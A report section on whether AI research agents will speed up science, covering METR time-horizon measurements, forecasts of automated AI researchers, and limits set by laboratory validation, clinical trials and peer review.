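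Science as a whole has changed less than these comparisons might suggest. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Most trends in vocabulary, structure, team size and range of topics continued after 2022 much as before. Most of an apparent sharp fall in the variety of topics in biology and medicine disappeared when the researchers removed 105 standard phrases, such as those in licences and contributor lists. Growth in the number of papers did speed up in physics and computer science.

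Some authors can publish much more while total output changes little. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang et al., 2025) found signs of language models in up to 22% of computer science papers and up to 9% of mathematics papers. If a fifth of authors wrote 40% more, total output would rise by only 8%. Use has since spread, as the title of *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) indicates. But Bekkerman and colleagues' data end in 2025, and even at OpenAI, people worked more hours than agents until June 2026. Any large effect of research agents would be too recent to appear in these records.

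## Expert arguments and forecasts about what will limit research agents

Much of the debate about how research agents will affect science depends on forecasts. Experts disagree about how soon an agent could finish a long project alone. They also disagree about how much this would speed up discovery, because someone still has to check whether the agent's results are true.

### OpenAI's target for March 2028

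In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. Later descriptions of this system vary. In a June 2026 plan, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant share of research alongside the company's staff, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *奥特曼押注2028* (2026). In September, OpenAI described an automated researcher that works under human supervision. Fortune described one that could set its own research questions.

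These versions require very different amounts of judgement. Directed agents could meet the June description by doing a large share of OpenAI's research without ever choosing a question, but the system Fortune describes would have to recognise which questions are worth asking. OpenAI could therefore meet the June description without meeting Fortune's. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reports that Pachocki also envisions "a whole research lab in a data center", with many agents that can work coherently for an indefinite time.

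### How long a task can agents finish?

Many forecasts start from a measure called the time horizon, which METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled people to complete them and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

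where t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's time horizon, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50% chance. With k at 1, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of finishing a 10-hour task. The horizon measures a task's difficulty for people, not how long the agent runs, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

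METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people METR times are new to each project, so they take longer than an employee who knows it well. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it with automatic tests.

By the spring of 2026, the best models were too capable for METR's tasks to measure well, and METR warned that its time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that time horizons are doubling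 every 3.6 months.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Some of the early growth also required relatively little improvement in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

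Agents do worse on the tasks that researchers actually give them. A November report by OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete research tasks with no human help, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

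The October agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than the March agents did on tasks half as long, so this real-world horizon more than doubled in seven months. But that horizon was still only about three hours, compared with about 40 on METR's tasks. Success rates also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

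The technologist Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much bigger gap at 80% reliability. Naam extrapolated METR's results using a general index of AI capability and estimated that the leading models had a horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies that agents at the two companies reached 80% only on tasks of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible. If nobody could complete a quarter of the tasks that researchers hand over, even a perfect agent would not reach 80%. The comparison at 50% is less sensitive to this problem but still shows a roughly 13-fold gap.

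The table extends both horizons to March 2028, 16 months after METR's update. The slower rate is roughly the trend from 2019 to 2025.

| Starting point | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 40 hours | 870 hours (about five months' work) | 195 hours (about five weeks) |
| Tasks at OpenAI, 3 hours | 65 hours (about a week and a half) | 15 hours (about two days) |

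An agent that can do five months' work could complete many research projects that a person sets, while one that needs help after two days would still need supervision, as an intern does. Even the longest of these horizons would not show whether the agent could choose a good project, because METR's main tasks do not test that.

METR's update also included tasks that rely more on judgement. Models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is easy in mathematics and coding but hard when success is vague or takes years to confirm.

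### What the forecasts assume

Recent forecasts of agents' capabilities have tended to be too cautious. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon on software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance of staying below 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called this forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. The working week in METR's November update matches the 40 hours at the top of Cotra's range, but on a different set of tasks.

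The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses time horizons to predict when AI will take over whole jobs. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was faster growth in time horizons. Another was that Kokotajlo now required the AI to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person one year, instead of three. He made this second change because one model impressed him, and it alone brings the date forward by about six months if horizons double steadily every four months (log₂ 3 × 4).

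In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that an Automated Coder may not correspond to any finite time horizon. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers, assuming that the speedup minus one keeps doubling. Engineers who work 1.5 times as fast with AI would then work 2, 3 and 5 times as fast after successive doublings.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made their boldest forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicting that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company would rather rely on this system alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Until November, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest AI progress of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

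Lifland and colleagues changed their view because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The group concludes that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold (2^0.8). But METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, which by the same calculation means AI alone contributed a speedup of 1.2-fold to 2.4-fold. If the speedup minus one doubles regularly, going from the low end of that range to the high end would take more than two and a half doublings. Outsiders cannot easily narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

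Researchers who build agents for other sciences tend to expect people to keep directing the work. In Google DeepMind's July 2026 essay, the computational biologist Natasha Latysheva expects scientists to start the day by reviewing what their agents did overnight and adjusting the agents' direction. Alex Davies, who works on AI for mathematics, can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians try to understand them and choose the next questions.

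| Forecast | Assumption about execution | Assumption about judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January 2026: 24-hour software tasks by the end of the year | Horizons keep growing slightly faster than before | None, since the tasks have clear goals |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026: Automated Coder by mid-2028 | Agents usually finish year-long coding tasks | Agents make engineering decisions, but people can still choose the research |
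| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026: Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Agents can do all AI research | Agents can replace the best people at choosing and interpreting research |
| Latysheva, July 2026: no date | Agents run experiments and analyses unattended | People guide the agents |
| Davies, July 2026: no date | Machines make mathematical discoveries | People choose the questions |

The 2027 forecast therefore depends on rapid improvement in the skill that was weakest in METR's latest tests. That could happen, since agents have often improved faster than forecasters expected, but a steady rise in time horizons is only indirect evidence that this skill will improve quickly. The forecast covers only AI research, where chips are the likely next limit. A superhuman researcher in biology would still need to test ideas in cells, animals and patients.

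### The case that validation will set the pace

In its argument about scarce laboratory time, Google DeepMind uses the philosopher Karl Popper's terms to say that agents have made conjectures cheap, while refutations in most fields are still slow and expensive. Biological tests are also less conclusive than a proof checker. Zitnik (2026) observes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true. If an experiment detects 80% of the true ones but also passes 10% of the false ones, 40 true and 95 false hypotheses pass. Fewer than a third of those that pass are true, and the laboratory has to test all 135 again. An agent that proposed 10,000 hypotheses of the same quality would create ten times as much work at both stages.

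The geneticist Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, lists many delays unrelated to forming hypotheses. A successful grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, and recruiting people for a clinical study takes years. Breeding mice of the right genetic type takes many months, and some must then grow old before an experiment gives its first useful result. If reading and forming hypotheses take up only 5% of a project, speeding them up hardly shortens the project.

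The 5% is illustrative and leaves out data analysis, which Blekhman also lists among the tasks that AI automates. Several of the delays also consist of human work, such as reviewers reading grant proposals, lawyers negotiating data agreements, and committees approving experiments on animals. These are shortages of people's time, though not mainly researchers' time, and agents could relieve some of them if institutions trusted agents with the work. Agents could also lengthen the queues by helping everyone apply for more grants.

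The speed of biological processes is harder to change. Human cells in culture typically divide about once a day, so growing a million from a single cell takes about 20 days. Yeast, which divides about every hour and a half, takes about 30 hours.

Laboratories can still remove the waiting before and after such steps. Blekhman describes a San Francisco company, Capable, which announced that it could go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. AI drug design is only one of the six parts of its platform, and the others include rapid synthesis, quality control and tests on cells and mice. The company has its own animal facility, approvals obtained in advance, and veterinarians on standby. Blekhman takes this as evidence that reorganising the laboratory produced the speed. AI may still have contributed, since a laboratory that returns results in a day needs new designs just as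 quickly. However fast the laboratory is, a one-day test can detect only effects that appear within a day.

### More experiments, or better ones

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), reply that society could run many more experiments in parallel. If AI takes over the intellectual work, the people who now do it can move into laboratories. In a ten-person group with six people at desks and four at the bench, moving all six to the bench would multiply the bench workforce by 2.5, provided there were enough instruments and the newcomers could learn the techniques. This would be a large increase for biology, but it could happen only once, and further growth would need robots or more people.

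Running experiments in parallel can shorten a project even when its steps depend on one another, but it uses more bench capacity. Suppose a drug needs three design choices with four options each. A laboratory that settles one choice at a time runs 12 experiments in three rounds. If it tests every combination at once, it needs only one round but 64 experiments. With ten such choices, testing every combination would take over a million experiments.

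Agents might reduce this cost by choosing experiments better. The results from Robin and Co-Scientist are encouraging but do not show how much the systems' rankings helped, because people tested mainly the candidates that the systems ranked highly. A commenter on Blekhman's essay suggested that whenever a laboratory tests an agent's top candidates, it should also test two or three that the agent ranked low. Over many rounds, the difference in success rates between the two groups would show whether the ranking is worth following.

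### Clinical trials

Medicine has the longest tests. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a US trade group, analysed drug programmes from 2011 to 2020 with two data companies:

| Stage | Average duration | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I, mainly safety | 2.3 years | 52.0% |
| Phase II, first evidence of benefit | 3.6 years | 28.9% |
| Phase III, large comparison | 3.3 years | 57.8% |
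| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 90.6% |
| Phase I to approval | 10.5 years | 7.9% |

Suppose the laboratory work before Phase I takes another five years. If agents did that work instantly, a new drug would still take more than ten years to reach patients.

Picking better drugs to test could help more than these durations suggest. If agents picked drugs well enough to double the Phase II success rate, the overall rate would also double, to about 16%. Companies would then need about six candidates for each approval instead of 13, although each new medicine would take just as long.

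Early evidence on this point is mixed. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reported in 2024 that 21 of 24 molecules discovered with AI had succeeded in Phase I trials, well above the usual rate, but only 4 of 10 had succeeded in Phase II. Ten trials are too few to distinguish that 40% from the usual 29%. The molecules also came from AI systems that were older and more specialised than today's agents.

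Rentosertib, one of the most advanced AI-designed drugs, took longer to test than to design. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule for the drug, which treats a fatal scarring disease of the lungs. The company took about 18 months to get from the target to a drug candidate, then about four more years to reach published Phase II results, in June 2025. In that trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 with the placebo. The results are promising, but the trial was small, and the drug still needed larger ones.

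Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more optimistic. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly, and small effects are hard to detect. A trial needs about 1,250 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 30% to 25%, but only about 60 to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 10%. If AI produced much more effective drugs, trials could enrol far fewer people and finish sooner.

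A small trial can miss rare side effects, however, and no trial can show what a drug does after five years until five years have passed. How long a trial takes also depends on the disease. In 2020, less than 100 days after enrolling its first patient, the RECOVERY trial in Britain showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduces deaths from severe COVID-19. Hospitals were full of suitable patients, the procedures were simple, and the main outcome was death within 28 days. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease could use the same procedures, but it would need far longer than 28 days to measure its outcome. RECOVERY shows that institutions can remove much of the delay when they treat it as urgent, as Blekhman wants them to, but it provides little support for the view that more intelligence is enough.

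Simulation could replace some tests. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to phase out animal tests for monoclonal antibodies, a common type of protein drug, partly in favour of computer models and lab-grown tissue. This could shorten the work before Phase I but leaves the human trials in place. Simulations are most reliable for effects that researchers have already measured, but many drugs fail because of effects nobody expected. Even AlphaFold2, one of the most successful prediction tools in biology, did not reduce the number of protein structures that biologists determined by experiment.

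### High but uneven returns to intelligence

Amodei agrees that intelligence alone cannot speed up everything, because research also needs things such as data, physical experiments that take time to run, and permission from human institutions. He still forecasts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He argues that a few discoveries account for much of the progress in biology, and that scientists could often have made them years earlier. For example, biologists first noticed the CRISPR sequences in bacteria in the 1980s, but took about 25 years to turn them into a tool for editing genes.

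The example is less clear than it looks because biologists spent part of those 25 years finding out what the sequences did. They showed by experiment in 2007 that CRISPR protects bacteria against viruses, and in 2012 that they could direct one of its proteins to cut chosen DNA. A more intelligent researcher might have started these experiments sooner but would still have had to run them. Amodei also doesn't estimate how long agents would need to get around the other limits, which he expects to matter most at first.

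Blekhman, a sceptic, makes a similar point about time. Computers did little for measured productivity until the late 1990s, after companies had reorganised their work around them. Blekhman expects science to follow the same path, with AI eventually bringing substantial gains. Amodei and Blekhman therefore disagree more about how fast people can stop validation from limiting research than about whether it does so now.

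### Building more capacity to test ideas

Many research facilities already have far more requests than they can meet. In late 2024, astronomers asked for about nine times as many hours on the James Webb Space Telescope as were available in its next year of observing. Agents that write more proposals cannot add telescope hours, though they might help identify the most informative observations.

Google DeepMind recommends that governments fund automated laboratories and open public laboratories to outside researchers who want to test AI predictions. The company has built its own laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London, and it funds independent scientists to test hypotheses from Co-Scientist. The US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a network of automated laboratories, and Britain has an £81 million Materials Innovation Factory. Both sums are modest. The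 $100 million is about 0.2% of the annual budget of the US National Institutes of Health.

The largest of these efforts is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. It puts the US Department of Energy in charge of linking the supercomputers, scientific data and experimental facilities of its 17 national laboratories with AI models from companies. The order also required the department to review how far its laboratories could use robots to run experiments, and to demonstrate a first working system on at least one scientific challenge within 270 days, by late August 2026. The department aims more broadly to double the productivity of American science within a decade, but it is too early to judge whether it will succeed.

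Automated laboratories have so far raised output quickly in narrow tasks, such as Ginkgo's tests of protein recipes. But the dispute over the A-Lab at Berkeley showed that running more experiments can move the bottleneck to interpreting the results. Google DeepMind acknowledges that automated laboratories suit only some fields, cost a lot to build and are still at an early stage.

### Peer review

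Even confirmed results need attention from other scientists, whose time is limited. Balazs Aczel and colleagues estimated that researchers spent more than 100 million hours reviewing papers in 2020, equivalent to 50,000 people working full time. Demand for reviews has grown since, at least in machine learning, where submissions to the NeurIPS conference rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. Blekhman writes that journals can now take months just to find willing reviewers.

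Peer review probably limits discovery less than laboratory work does, because researchers can read and build on a preprint before any journal accepts it. But peer review determines who gets funding and which results people trust. The experts who review papers also run laboratories, so if agents double the number of papers without improving them, reviewing takes up time that agents had saved those researchers elsewhere.

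Funders have begun to rely less on written applications. Britain's Medical Research Council has reinstated interviews for shortlisted applicants, which could favour established scientists and raise costs. Google DeepMind wants reviewers to have their own agents, starting with fairly objective tasks such as finding errors. Many journals and funders still ban reviewers from using AI, although the company says many reviewers use it secretly.
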